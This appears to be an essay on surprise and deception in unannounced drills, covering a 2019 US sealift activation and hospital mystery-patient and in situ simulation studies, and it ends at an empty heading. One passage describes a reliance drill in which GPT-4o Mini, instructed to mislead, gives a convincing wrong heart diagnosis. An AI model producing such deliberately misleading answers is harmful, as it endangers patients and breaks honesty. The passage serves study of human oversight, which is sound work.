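# Realism and trust in unannounced drills, simulated phishing and AI failure exercises

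## Surprise, deception and consent in exercises

In emergency planning, an exercise is a rehearsal in which people respond to an invented fire, flood, cyberattack or equipment failure so that they, and whoever is in charge of them, can find out how they would cope with a real one. Organisers usually tell the participants beforehand. If they don't, it is called a *no-notice exercise*. Organisations that depend on AI systems can also rehearse the failure of those systems, and they too have to decide whether to warn participants.

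Suppose a hospital's managers want to know whether its doctors would notice if the AI system that suggests diagnoses started to make mistakes. They could plant a few wrong suggestions and see who objects. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) calls this a reliance drill. If the managers warn the doctors, the doctors will read that week's suggestions with unusual care, and the drill will show only how well they find errors when they are looking for them. An unannounced drill would come closer to answering the managers' question, but the hospital would be giving its own doctors false medical advice without their knowledge. A bank that uses AI to screen payments for fraud faces the same choice, with customers in place of patients.

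### Surprise without deception

Arguments about such tests tend to conflate surprise with deception. *Surprise* means withholding the time or content of a test, so that people lose the chance to prepare. *Deception* means presenting the test as a real event until it is over, which leads people to act on a false belief. They may call the police or a spouse, for example.

An ordinary fire drill involves plenty of surprise but hardly any deception. Office staff don't know when the alarm will ring, but the wardens will tell anyone who asks that it is a drill. The US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling, runs larger exercises in the same way. BSEE's *Exercise and Training Compliance* describes exercises in which officials direct an operator, without notice, to respond to a hypothetical oil spill. Everyone knows from the start that no oil has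 leaked, but the operator may still have to notify the emergency authorities, call in its people and deploy its equipment. It can refuse only if taking part could compromise safety.

Deception without surprise is rarer, since a test that passes for a real event usually has to arrive unannounced.

### Four levels of notice

Notice of an exercise can range from an announced date to total secrecy. The table shows four points on this range, and its right-hand column gives what the hospital might tell its doctors at each.

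| Level of notice | What the doctors hear beforehand |
|---|---|
| Date and scenario announced | "On Tuesday from ten o'clock the system will give some wrong diagnoses. Report the ones you find." |
| Window announced | "At some point in March we will test how you work with the system." |
| Standing programme, with known rules and unknown timing | "A few times a year some suggestions will be wrong on purpose. We won't say when. We will never do it in the emergency department, and we will tell you the same day." |
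| Full concealment | Nothing |

Official guidance often assumes something near the top of the table. Under the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024), for British emergency planners, participants get a briefing note with an outline of the scenario and the date and timings, if the planners know them. Planners may keep the scenario very vague at first if the aim is to rehearse readiness, because it would be unrealistic for people to know exactly which risk was coming. Participants may therefore know the date of an exercise but not what it will involve.

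Oil regulation has something close to an announced window. In slides from about 2004, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told facility owners that they might or might not receive a notice of "Intent to Exercise" before an unannounced exercise.

The same industry has a well-developed standing programme of unannounced exercises. The *2016 National Preparedness for Response Exercise Program (PREP) Guidelines* (2016), from the U.S. Coast Guard, EPA, BSEE and the pipeline regulator PHMSA, call them one of the "cornerstones" of oil-spill preparedness. The agencies also publish limits on them. The Coast Guard may hold at most four a year in each of its port zones, and the EPA may test at most 10 percent of the companies with response plans in each of its regions a year. A pipeline operator need not take part more than once in 36 months unless earlier results give a reason. According to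 the EPA's slides, an exercise lasts at most four hours and involves an imaginary spill of at most 2,100 gallons. A company therefore knows roughly how often officials might turn up, for how long and with what sort of problem, but not on which day. The Coast Guard was still setting requirements for these exercises for fiscal year 2025.

European banking comes close to full concealment in "threat-led penetration testing", where testers attack a bank the way real intruders would. The ECB (2025) covers these tests, which fall under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in a guide for the banks it supervises. Copla's *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Requirements*, a vendor's summary, describes testers working on live systems while the bank's defenders remain unaware. This is a borderline case because the law is public. A defender at a large bank can know that such a test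 will come some year, but nobody tells them that a particular intrusion is the test.

A standing programme may or may not involve deception. The oil inspectors announce themselves, but in *simulated phishing*, where an employer sends its staff imitation fraudulent emails to test or train them, the email has to pass for a real one until the reader clicks on or reports it, even if everybody knows the company sends them.

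### Who knows, and what the others have agreed to

A *trusted agent* is someone who knows about a concealed exercise beforehand so that they can supervise it, answer questions and stop it. American federal doctrine uses the term more narrowly. The glossary of the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) defines a trusted agent as a member of the planning team whom the others trust not to reveal the scenario to the players. But once the players believe that the event is real, keeping the secret matters less than having someone within reach who can tell a frightened nurse the truth and stop the exercise if a real emergency comes in. Planners who follow the federal doctrine prepare for such an emergency with a contingency plan to pause, postpone or cancel the exercise. The European bank tests have a control team for the same purpose, which watches for real incidents and for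 any risk of real damage to data.

An *exercise marker* is a word, label or signal that identifies a message as part of an exercise. Under the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, all exercise documents and messages should carry a clear marker. A deceptive test has to break this rule for the players, but not for everyone. A hospital, for example, could hide the marker from its doctors and still show it to the pharmacist who checks their prescriptions.

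*Standing consent* is agreement that people give in advance to tests at unknown times, within known rules. It can cover deception. For example, anyone who sits down to play poker has agreed to let the others bluff. But few employees will turn down a condition of their job, so their agreement may not mean much. An organisation's consent also doesn't count as its employees' consent. When a bank's management arranges a test attack, the security staff on the night shift may not have agreed to be tested.

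The *debrief* comes last. The organisers tell participants what they staged, why, and what they learned. British planners hold a "hot debrief" before people disperse. In banking, the attackers and defenders review the test together. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) covers this practice for the closing phase, and Copla lists it as mandatory under DORA. After a deceptive test, the debrief also has to correct the false belief, which people may keep acting on until then. For Hunter and colleagues, the debrief after a test with wrong AI answers also serves to stop people from drawing the wrong lesson and distrusting the system altogether.

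### What a warning does to the measurement

The case for surprise is easiest to see if one splits up the time that an organisation takes to respond to a failure:

*response time = noticing + deciding + acting*

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an AI system on a ward starts recommending wrong doses at 9:00. A pharmacist notices at 11:00, the manager decides at 11:20 to switch the system off, and by 11:30 the ward is working from paper charts. The response took 150 minutes, 120 of which passed before anyone noticed the problem. If the hospital runs the same failure as an exercise that everyone has known about for a week, the pharmacist is looking for bad doses and finds one within 10 minutes. The manager has read the procedure that morning and decides in 5 minutes. The paper charts are ready, so the changeover takes another 5, and the hospital records a response time of 20 minutes.

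People respond faster to an exercise when they have been warned about it, mostly because they know there is something to notice and so notice it sooner. The rest of the difference comes from preparation, which also helps them decide and act faster.

Exercises can also leave out noticing by starting the clock only when someone reports the problem. The federal doctrine's example of a well-written objective is for the staff of a fictional Central City to issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes "of initial notification". That is a sensible target for people whose job begins with a phone call, but it doesn't measure how long the spill would go on before anyone reported it. The unannounced oil exercises have the same gap. Officials bring the news of the spill with them, so the exercises test whether an unprepared company can decide and act once it knows about a spill.

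Announced exercises are still useful. People learn from them, and they reveal problems such as missing keys and dead phone numbers with little trouble. A team that fails with a week's warning would presumably fail without it, but a pass is only weak evidence that the team would succeed unwarned. Unannounced exercises can also distort results, because a single test catches people on one particular day, and afterwards they may be on the lookout for the next. The American oil regulators ask for a mix of announced and unannounced exercises.

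### Outages, slow service and fluent wrong answers

How much a warning undermines an exercise depends on what the exercise simulates, and an AI system can fail in at least three ways that matter here.

In an outage, people can easily tell that the system has stopped because the screen is blank or shows an error. The organisation wants to find out whether they can still do the work by hand and whether they know who is allowed to make the switch. A warning mostly spoils the test of how prepared staff are, since they can print their lists the evening before.

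A slow or degraded service is less clear-cut. The system still runs, but it takes a minute to return an answer that used to take a second, or it loses one request in five. People notice the problem fairly soon but keep trying. They are likely to lose time deciding when to give up, because nobody has told them at what point they should.

A fluent wrong answer carries no sign that it is wrong. Hunter and colleagues made an example with GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it about a 35-year-old woman who was short of breath and had a wide split in her second heart sound. The correct answer, which the model typically gives, is an atrial septal defect, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. When an added instruction told it to mislead the user convincingly, the model answered aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and briefly explained how that condition changes the timing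 of the heart sounds, an answer that a doctor in a hurry could easily accept.

The human side of this failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In the research that Hunter and colleagues review, it appears particularly in complex situations and under time pressure, both of which are common on hospital wards. They also cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires the makers of high-risk systems to take account of people's tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced".

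People may never notice a fluent wrong answer, which leaves no response time to record, so the sensible measure is the share of wrong answers they catch. Organisers can announce a staged outage as an exercise in its first minute and still learn whether the ward can work on paper, but they can't label a wrong answer without revealing the error that the doctors are supposed to find. A test of this kind therefore needs some deception about the individual answer, even if the doctors have agreed to the programme and know its rules.

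### What a test can cost

The most immediate harm is distress among people who believe for minutes or hours that a danger is real. Milder distress can outlast the test. Hunter and colleagues worry about workplaces where employees are anxious because someone may trick them at any moment, and they want organisers to monitor mental health and morale. Resentment is separate from distress and may begin only at the debrief, when people who were never frightened learn that their employer lied to them.

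Exercises can harm bystanders who never agreed to take part, such as the patient whose doctor accepts a planted diagnosis. In Hawaii in 2018, a no-notice missile drill ended with a real alert to the whole state, as Wiley (2018) told the US communications regulator in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. Where outsiders might walk into a live exercise, the Cabinet Office wants a separate control team to keep them apart from it, and American planners make public announcements beforehand. For AI systems, Hunter and colleagues tie the acceptable degree of realism to how sure the investigators are that they can end the test before it does serious harm. Investigators should be less sure where time is short, decisions are irreversible or there are few fail-safes. In a hospital, a manager could secretly time the drills to avoid emergencies, or some doctors could have the right to suspend them. In nuclear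 command and control, Hunter and colleagues would never allow such a drill outside a training environment.

Finally, drills can damage the reporting of real incidents. Staff who have sat through many tests may mistake a genuine failure for another test and wait for someone to confirm it. Staff who feel tricked by the security team or the safety office may stop reporting problems to it. Hunter and colleagues add that some users may avoid the drills by turning to AI systems that their employer does not monitor, where nobody would see errors of any kind. On the other hand, people who expect tests may report more. An organisation can't tell from its drill scores which of these is happening. It would have to track reports of genuine errors, which are much harder to interpret because nobody planted the errors or knows how many there were.

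## The no-notice activation of US sealift ships in 2019

The United States keeps cargo ships in reserve to carry tanks, trucks and supplies overseas at the start of a war. In 2019 it had 61, with an average age of 44 years. The Navy's Military Sealift Command was responsible for 15 and the Maritime Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, for the other 46. Private companies manage the ships, and civilian merchant mariners sail them. The ships usually stay in port with small permanent crews, but each must be able to sail within five days of an order.

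It is hard to tell from the dock whether a ship could do this. In the Persian Gulf War, 75 percent of the Maritime Administration's reserve ships missed their deadlines, mainly because they were in poor condition and crews were hard to find, according to GAO's *Ready Reserve Force* (1994), a report by the US Congress's auditors. Since 1994 US Transportation Command, which is in charge of moving American forces, has checked on the fleet through "turbo activations", no-notice exercises in which it usually orders a few ships to get ready for sea. The managers know that such orders will come, but not when or for which ships.

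In *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* (2019), a study for the research organisation RAND, Martin and Yardley found that by 2019 some ships had activated several times and others rarely or never. They called the condition of the many ships that had not activated recently "a major unknown", and recommended activating several ships at once and keeping them at sea for several days. The heads of Transportation Command and the Maritime Administration had warned Congress in March about the fleet's age and reliability. In September, Transportation Command ran Turbo Activation 19-Plus, a much larger exercise than usual.

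### Thirty-three ships, five days each

The command ordered 28 ships to activate on Monday, 16 September 2019, three more on Wednesday and another two on Saturday. Each had 120 hours to take on a full crew and get its living quarters and cargo gear ready. The ships had 333 mariners on board in total and needed 683 more. The managing companies had to find them with the help of the maritime unions. The Coast Guard and the American Bureau of Shipping, which certifies ships, had to send inspectors to all 33 ships at about the same time.

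The ships then went to sea without cargo for trials. As The Maritime Executive reported in *MSC* (2019), the trials included an eight-hour speed run and tests of the anchor gear, the steering and the plant that makes fresh water. Crews also practised sailing through a simulated minefield and darkening their ships at night.

### How 82 percent became 41 percent

By Saturday evening, 23 of the first 28 ships (82 percent) had sailed on time, the maritime historian Salvatore Mercogliano reported in *The Long Gray Line* (2019). In December the command put the fleet's overall success rate at 40.7 percent. The two figures are compatible because the first covers only on-time departures among ships the command had ordered to sea. The command calculated the overall rate from three other rates, which Mercogliano sets out in *Turbo Activation* (2019).

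| Rate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for tasking | Ships not broken down or in major maintenance when the order came, out of the whole fleet | 39 of 61 (63.9%) |
| Ready for sea | Ships ready within 120 hours, out of those ordered to activate | 27 of 33 (81.8%) |
| Qualitative mission success | Ships with no fault that would have delayed a mission, out of those ready on time | 21 of 27 (77.8%) |
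| Cumulative fleet success | The three rates above, multiplied together | 40.7% |

The calculation is:

*0.639 × 0.818 × 0.778 = 0.407*

The command multiplies the rates because a ship is useful in an emergency only if it is available when the order comes, gets ready in time and then works. The rates leave 39 of the fleet's 61 ships available, about 32 of them ready on time and about 25 of those in working order. The last two numbers are estimates based on the assumption that the six available ships the command didn't call would have done as well as the 33 it did. Only 21 ships met the deadline and then avoided serious faults. Defense News therefore treated an estimate as a count when it reported that 40.7 percent of the 61 ships "were fully ready".

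Mercogliano also reports that nine ships had faults that could have affected a mission, but a rate of 77.8 percent fits the count of six in The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019), not nine. The nine may include ships that sailed late, such as the *Fisher*, which also had engine trouble at sea.

The target was 85 percent, and nearly half of the shortfall existed before the activation order because twelve ships had serious breakdowns and ten were in planned maintenance. Even if every ship the command called had performed perfectly, the overall rate would have been only 63.9 percent.

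### What went wrong on the ships

Six ships missed the five-day deadline. Rain and high water from Tropical Storm Imelda held up the *Cape Texas* and the *Cape Trinity* in Beaumont, Texas, and the *Regulus* was too tall to pass under a bridge on its way to sea. The *Fisher* sailed two days late because of a faulty voyage data recorder, the ship's black box, and the *Gilliland* a few hours late because of a valve problem. The *Capella* had a cabin fire and needed another Coast Guard inspection.

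Excluding the three ships in Texas, on the grounds that a storm doesn't reflect the ships' condition, would raise the on-time rate to 27 of 30 but the overall rate only to about 45 percent. But they arguably should count, because a war could also start in bad weather.

The faults at sea were more worrying. Four of the fleet's newest and largest vehicle carriers took part, each with room for roughly 350,000 square feet of cargo, and none completed its speed run at the intended 24 knots. The *Fisher* reached only 18 knots because bolts holding a turbocharger in place had sheared, and the *Benavidez* reached only 16.4 because its engine cooling water ran too hot. On the *Mendonca*, two main engines failed to share the load properly, which cast doubt on whether it should cross an ocean. Three other ships could not communicate securely, and three had fresh-water plants that their crews couldn't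 repair without returning to port.

### Readiness on paper

Transportation Command could normally look up the ships' readiness without running an exercise. The companies that managed the ships reported serious faults, and officials listed each ship in a military database as available, available with limitations or not available. Planners used these entries to work out how much equipment they could move in a war.

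The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of Surge Sealift Readiness Reporting* (2020) checked the entries for fiscal years 2017 and 2018, before the big exercise, and concluded that Military Sealift Command had misreported the readiness of all 15 of its ships. In 32 cases inspectors had found faults serious enough to require the most severe kind of fault report, and in 28 of those the contractor had not filed one. The *Benavidez* stayed listed as available for 43 days after an inspection found major faults, including sheared turbocharger bolts, the same problem that slowed its sister ship the *Fisher* in 2019.

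This need not mean that anyone lied. Military Sealift Command trusted the contractors and captains, and had no procedure for comparing their reports with the inspectors'. The database also understated the number of days that three ships were available. The Maritime Administration defined availability differently, counting a ship with a serious fault as available if the crew could fix the fault within five days. Even so, it listed the *Cape Race* as available for 99 days while the ship had an unresolved steering fault that barred it from sailing.

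Transportation Command disputed part of the audit, saying the auditors had wrongly treated every "major" finding as a reason to keep a ship in port and had misunderstood the engineering of three ships, including the *Benavidez*. The auditors replied that Military Sealift Command's own inspection reports defined major findings as conditions that prevented a ship from carrying out its mission. They had also asked for the assessment that supposedly cleared the *Benavidez* but never received it. Transportation Command did accept some of the errors, so the disagreement is over how much misreporting there was.

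The exercise gives separate evidence that ships on the available list may not be fit to sail. The command called 33 ships from that list, and 12 of them were late or had a serious fault (9 of 30 excluding the ships in Texas). The audit didn't need surprise, but an auditor comparing documents can find only faults that an inspector has already recorded, whereas a sea trial can find new ones. The exercise couldn't show whether any of the 22 ships listed as unavailable were usable, because the command accepted their listed status without checking it and left them in port.

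An organisation that depends on AI could use both methods. If nearly every department reports that it can work without the AI system, managers could first check whether anyone has updated the manual procedures. They could then switch the system off for a few hours in randomly chosen departments where a failure would do no harm, including some that say they aren't ready.

### How much did the lack of notice reveal?

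Nobody ran the same activation with a warning for comparison, as researchers have done with hospital inspections, so we can only ask which of the failures a warning would have prevented.

The 22 unavailable ships were already on a list, so the command could have counted them at any time. Advance warning might have changed the number, though, since managers could have hurried repairs or put off maintenance. A ship's status can change within months. A chart shown to Congress in March listed 13 ships as not mission capable, and four of those sailed on time in September.

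Of the six late ships, a warning would probably have helped the *Fisher* and the *Gilliland*, whose crews could have found the broken recorder and the bad valve earlier. Someone might also have checked whether the *Regulus* could clear the bridge. A warning wouldn't have prevented the storm and probably wouldn't have prevented the fire.

The engine faults appeared because crews ran the engines hard for hours. An announced sea trial would have found them too, unless the managers had used the warning to run their own trial first and repair whatever broke. The repairs would have helped those ships, but the command would have learned less about the rest of the fleet, which nobody had prepared.

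The effect of the exercise's scale is easier to judge, because the earlier, smaller activations also came without notice. The command wanted to know whether unions, inspectors and technicians could serve dozens of ships at once, and apparently they could. Captain Hans Lynch, who was in charge on the East Coast, told reporters that no ship had major problems for lack of an inspector or a specialist. The command also judged the number and skill of the mariners satisfactory. The larger scale revealed no new bottleneck, but 6 late ships out of 33 are much better evidence about a fleet than 1 out of 3.

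On this evidence, going to sea exposed the worst faults. The lack of notice mattered mainly because it kept managers from preparing the ships, so the command saw them in roughly their everyday condition.

### Real orders for an exercise

The exercise involved hardly any deception. Transportation Command publicly called it a readiness exercise as it began, in an announcement that Naval News carried as *US Transportation Command launches major Turbo Activation sealift exercise*, and the unions advertised the jobs as ten-day voyages. The orders were still real, so companies had to hire crews and the ships had to sail. A false story about a war would have added little to the test of the machinery, because sheared bolts slow a ship whatever its crew believe.

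A false story could also have done harm. Mercogliano noted in *Ready or Not, Here Comes the Ready Reserve Force!* (2019) that the exercise began in the same week as an attack on two Saudi oil plants. Tensions with Iran were rising, and some people speculated about the true purpose of the activation even though the command had stated it. If the command had pretended to be mobilising for war, foreign governments might have believed it too.

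The command's openness about the exercise made the crewing results harder to interpret. Some mariners turned down the short jobs to protect longer commitments, and others may have taken them to fill a gap between voyages. Neither group's choice shows how many would volunteer for a war of unknown length. Mark Buzby, the Maritime Administrator, told Defense News that he had enough people to get the ships to sea, but that the trouble would come four to six months later, when crews wanted relief. He estimated that a long operation would be short about 1,800 mariners. To test mariners' willingness to sail into a war, the command would have had to lie to hundreds of civilians about where they were going. Even then, a ten-day exercise could not have shown whether enough relief crews would be available four months later.

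The activation seems to have caused the people involved little trouble. Companies and unions contacted some mariners who hadn't sailed in years and would have had to renew their certificates first. Mercogliano, The Maritime Executive and Defense News mention no complaints about the lack of warning, but they also quote no union officials or ordinary crew members. Those who sailed had at least accepted the job knowing what it was, which staff can't do when their employer tests them in secret.

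### Later activations

Inside Defense reported that Vice Admiral Dee Mewbourne, the deputy head of Transportation Command, wrote that the exercise had "validated known concerns". Engine and generator breakdowns were already increasing two years earlier, according to GAO's *The Surge Sealift Fleet* (2017). The exercise mostly quantified a problem that the people in charge had been describing for years.

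The command held another large activation in August 2021, calling up 18 of its 54 remaining ships. Mercogliano (*Turbo Activation*, 2021) counted 15 that sailed, including the *Regulus* and the *Capella*, which had both missed the deadline in 2019. Hurricane Ida kept two of the others in port. Pandemic quarantine stretched the preparations beyond five days, so the two exercises can't be compared on punctuality. The command had not yet published the results of the sea trials when he wrote. The ships again carried no cargo, and the crews signed on for a fixed period, as they had in 2019.

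The Army has since tested the loading as well. According to the U.S. Army's *America's Achilles' Heel*, Army units in Operation Turbo Fusion moved thousands of vehicles and containers through four seaports over more than 75 days. They ran into problems that the Army expects would be far worse in a major war.

Replacing the old ships has gone slowly. In 2018 the Navy planned to extend the lives of 31 ships, buy about 26 used ones and build new ones. By February 2025 it and its partner agencies had extended 6, bought 7 and started building none, according to DoD OIG's *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (2025). All six extensions date from fiscal year 2019, which ended the day after the exercise. The Defense Department blacked out the fleet's current readiness figures in the public version of the report.

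## Hospitals tested with and without warning

Several research teams have made the comparison that the sealift exercise lacked, giving the same test to some hospital staff with a warning and to others without one. New York City's health department has also sent actors unannounced into emergency departments for more than a decade. In the direct comparisons, the warning mattered less than one might expect, partly because of what the researchers measured and partly because some of the people warned had little reason to use the warning.

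### Actors with a fever

Between December 2015 and May 2016, actors visited emergency departments across New York City and, when staff asked, reported a recent fever. Some also described respiratory symptoms and a trip to the Middle East, which together suggest MERS, a dangerous viral infection. Others said they had been to Europe and wore a measles rash made with theatrical make-up. Either disease can spread through a waiting room, so staff were supposed to mask and isolate the patient. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 of these "mystery patient" drills, 53 with measles and 42 with MERS. The city had invited 50 hospitals to take part, and 49 agreed.

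At most two employees at each hospital knew about the drill. These trusted agents helped to arrange the visit, and one of them came in with an evaluator, who stayed in the department and recorded times on a standard form. The actor was also the controller and ended the drill after a clinician's first evaluation. If 30 minutes passed without triage (the quick assessment that decides who needs care soonest), the organisers stopped the drill and counted it as a failure. Afterwards they debriefed all participants. The drills deceived the staff, but the deception ended on the spot, and pretending to be a feverish traveller is much milder than pretending to be an armed intruder.

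Staff masked and isolated the actor in 74 drills (78 percent), and 19 of the 49 hospitals failed at least once. The median time from entry to masking was 1.5 minutes, and the longest was 47 minutes. The median time from entry to isolation was 8.5 minutes, and the longest was 57 minutes. These medians slightly understate the delays because they exclude the 11 actors who never got a mask and the 19 who never got an isolation room.

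Of the 21 failures, 11 happened in the 14 drills where staff never asked about recent travel. Staff masked and isolated only 3 of the actors in those drills, compared with 71 of the 81 they did ask. Asking might not have prevented all 11 failures, since a department that forgets to ask may be overwhelmed or careless in other ways, and Foote and colleagues did not examine how busy the departments were.

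They also ran no announced drills for comparison. But the question takes seconds to ask, and a clerk who knew that an actor playing an infectious patient was coming that morning would presumably ask everyone with a fever. Only 36 percent of staff washed their hands, and a warning would probably have raised that figure too.

The best evidence on how the drills affect morale comes from a sister programme. Ali and Williams (2019), in *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases*, report 50 drills at 41 of the city's community health centres. About 95 percent of the 132 participants who answered a questionnaire agreed that the drill was realistic and had left them better prepared. That is encouraging, but the participants may have included members of the drill team, and the questions were about the drill's usefulness, apparently not about whether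 the receptionists minded being deceived.

### A sick duck

In the newest round, both the disease and the date were a surprise. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes 73 drills between January and June 2026 in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. The actors had a cough, a reported fever and one pink eye, but they hadn't travelled. When someone asked about contact with sick people, they said they had tried to rescue a sick duck in Central Park, which made bird flu a possibility.

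Staff asked about travel in 58 of the 73 drills, but on arrival they asked about sick birds or other animals in only 7. They masked and isolated the actor in 44 drills (60 percent). If nobody had asked about animals by the time a clinician appeared, the actor told the duck story anyway, but staff still recognised the risk of bird flu in only 45 of 71 drills. The screening routines apparently suited diseases brought in by travellers. If staff had known which disease the drill would involve, but not the date, they would surely have asked about birds more often.

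Actual performance may have been worse than these figures. Once a facility had a drill date, its coordinator received a one-page handout on bird flu, and the organisers encouraged facilities to train their staff. Kyaw and colleagues also warn that some participants may have found out about the drill. Someone local has to help arrange a drill like this, and that person works with the staff who aren't supposed to know about it.

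### Danish inspectors who came three months early

The New York drills measure what unwarned staff do. Measuring the effect of a warning also requires a warned group, and *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) had both. It studied accreditation, in which outside inspectors check a hospital against a set of standards. Hospitals usually know the date 6 to 12 months ahead, and critics say this leads them to make themselves look better than they usually are. In 2014 the Danish accreditation institute decided to test whether surprise visits would work better.

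Of the 30 public hospitals invited, 23 took part. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to an unannounced inspection and 11 to an announced one. Every hospital got a date for a meeting where the inspectors would present their findings, and assumed that the inspection would take up the two days before it. It did at the 11 hospitals in the announced group, but inspectors arrived at the other 12 about three months early. A nurse and a doctor spent two days in each hospital and rated the departments they visited on 113 indicators covering the hospital's organisation, the patient's path through it, and safety.

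Hospitals inspected without notice fully met the standard in 96.0 percent of ratings, and those given notice did so in 96.5 percent. In the statistical analysis, the difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.5 points worse without notice to 1.3 points better. The researchers had expected inspectors to find twice as many failures without notice (10 percent of ratings instead of 5), and the result rules that out.

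The result doesn't rule out a smaller effect that could still matter. Failures were so rare that an increase of 2.5 percentage points, from 3.5 to about 6 percent, would have meant roughly 70 percent more of them. Inspectors also gave the lowest of their four grades 103 times in hospitals inspected without warning and 65 times in those given notice (1.3 and 0.9 percent of the ratings on that scale). But Ehlers and colleagues didn't test that difference separately, and a couple of weak hospitals could account for it.

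A bigger problem with using the trial to judge the effect of surprise is that managers who knew the inspection date may have done nothing to prepare. The hospitals had agreed to take part on the condition that the results would stay private and would not affect their accreditation, and Danish doctors had been complaining for years about the time they spent preparing for inspections. Ehlers and colleagues heard rumours that managers had not prepared but couldn't confirm them. If the rumours were true, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. The unannounced group also had some warning, since it expected inspectors three months later and could already have started to prepare.

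The inspectors reported that their early, surprise visits caused no more practical difficulty than other visits, and that managers and staff at those hospitals gave positive feedback.

### Staff who can see the inspector

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has inspected them without notice since 2006, but staff know about an inspection once the inspectors introduce themselves. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* compares patients on Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people, who were admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Mortality was lower in the inspection weeks, particularly at major teaching hospitals, according to the conclusion quoted in Credentialing Resource Center's *Heard this week* (2017).

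The researchers suggest that staff changed how they worked while the inspectors were around. If so, the inspectors saw an unusually good week even though nobody had been able to prepare for it. The mystery patients avoided this problem because staff did not know anyone was watching. A test of everyday habits may therefore need to deceive staff as well as surprise them.

Surprise inspections may still be worthwhile because they could keep hospitals ready all year. The Danish trial couldn't test this, because one early visit doesn't teach a hospital to expect others. Australia has since made short-notice inspections mandatory for all its hospitals. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment*, an Australian study protocol from 2026, gives 48 hours as an example of short notice and notes that the Danish researchers did not look at safety culture.

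### Simulated emergencies on working wards

Hospitals also rehearse emergencies with their own staff. In an *in situ simulation*, a team treats a manikin on a real ward with the ward's own equipment. If the session is unannounced, the usual alarm goes out, and the deception lasts a few minutes, until people reach the bed and learn that the patient is a manikin.

In *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation*, Bentley, Meshel and colleagues (2022) describe the 74 unannounced cardiac arrest simulations they ran over two years at Elmhurst, a public hospital in New York. Monthly emails told staff that unannounced simulations would take place and that participation was voluntary. The sessions revealed 106 different hidden hazards. A bedside button labelled "Code Blue", the usual term for a cardiac arrest, called the nursing station instead of the cardiac arrest team. A kit for putting a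 needle into an adult's bone contained only children's needles. The organisers had it restocked at once, and staff used it later that day on a real patient in cardiac arrest on the same unit.

An announced session could also have revealed the wrong needles, if nobody had checked the kit beforehand. Bentley and colleagues wanted surprise mainly for the first few minutes, when doctors and nurses have to find the patient from a pager message and decide who is in charge. They recorded 27 failures to assign roles. In an announced simulation, people know where to go and may have agreed on a leader before it starts. Evans, Woodruff and colleagues (2022) largely agree in *GENESISS 2*, a review of such programmes. They say both formats can uncover hazards, but unannounced tests are better suited to examining response times and the choice of a leader.

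Two teams have directly compared announced and unannounced sessions. Freund, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *Unannounced vs announced in situ simulation of emergency teams*, planned one unannounced session and one with an hour's warning on each of eight days in an emergency department, and completed 11 of the 16. Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *IN SITU*, ran 13 announced and 5 unannounced sessions at a trauma centre in Quebec in 2021, during the pandemic.

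| Measure | With notice | Without notice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who rated their learning good or very good (Freund and colleagues) | 33 of 50 | 27 of 47 |
| Staff who found the session stressful or unpleasant (Freund and colleagues) | 12 of 50 | 2 of 47 |
| Hidden hazards found per session (Truchot and colleagues) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Planned sessions cancelled (Truchot and colleagues) | 4 of 17 | 4 of 9 |
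| Patients who left unseen in the next six hours, on average (Truchot and colleagues) | 4.3 | 8.4 |

Neither difference that Freund and colleagues found was statistically significant. The difference in stress is still odd, because it is in the opposite direction from what one would expect. Perhaps people mostly spend the hour's warning worrying. Truchot and colleagues object that anyone who had an announced session in the morning could guess what was coming in the afternoon, which would make the two formats more alike than they seem.

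Their own comparison has the opposite problem, because much more than the notice differed. Staff in the announced sessions were volunteers who came in before their shifts, while those in the unannounced ones were on duty and had to leave their patients when the hospital was short of nurses. In interviews, staff preferred the announced format, where they had more time to talk afterwards and didn't have to worry about who was covering for them. One nurse said that some colleagues walked off when they saw the manikin, as a protest against their working conditions. That is a real drawback, but longer notice wouldn't necessarily have prevented it if the hospital had still taken the nurses from their patients.

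The high figure for patients who left without seeing anyone may have little to do with surprise. The unannounced sessions took place between mid-morning and early afternoon, while nearly all the announced ones took place at about 7 or 8 in the morning. On average, about 28 new patients had come to the department's walk-in area in the six hours before an unannounced session, compared with about 10 before an announced one, and more patients leave when a department is busy. The equal number of hazards is also weak evidence, because it is based on only five hazards in five unannounced sessions.

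### Who finds it stressful

A longer programme on a maternity unit better shows how staff attitudes develop. In *Unannounced in situ simulation of obstetric emergencies*, Sørensen, Lottrup and colleagues (2014) surveyed staff before and after a series of unannounced sessions in 2007. Support rose from 70 to 89 percent. Beforehand, 26 percent expected the sessions to be stressful and unpleasant, and afterwards 33 percent said they had been, so some staff evidently approved of the drills despite disliking them.

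The averages also hide a difference between professions. A quarter of the midwives (15 of 59) were anxious about the simulations, but none of the obstetricians were, so a hospital that asked only its obstetricians would have missed the anxiety. The abstract doesn't explain the difference.

### When real patients need the staff

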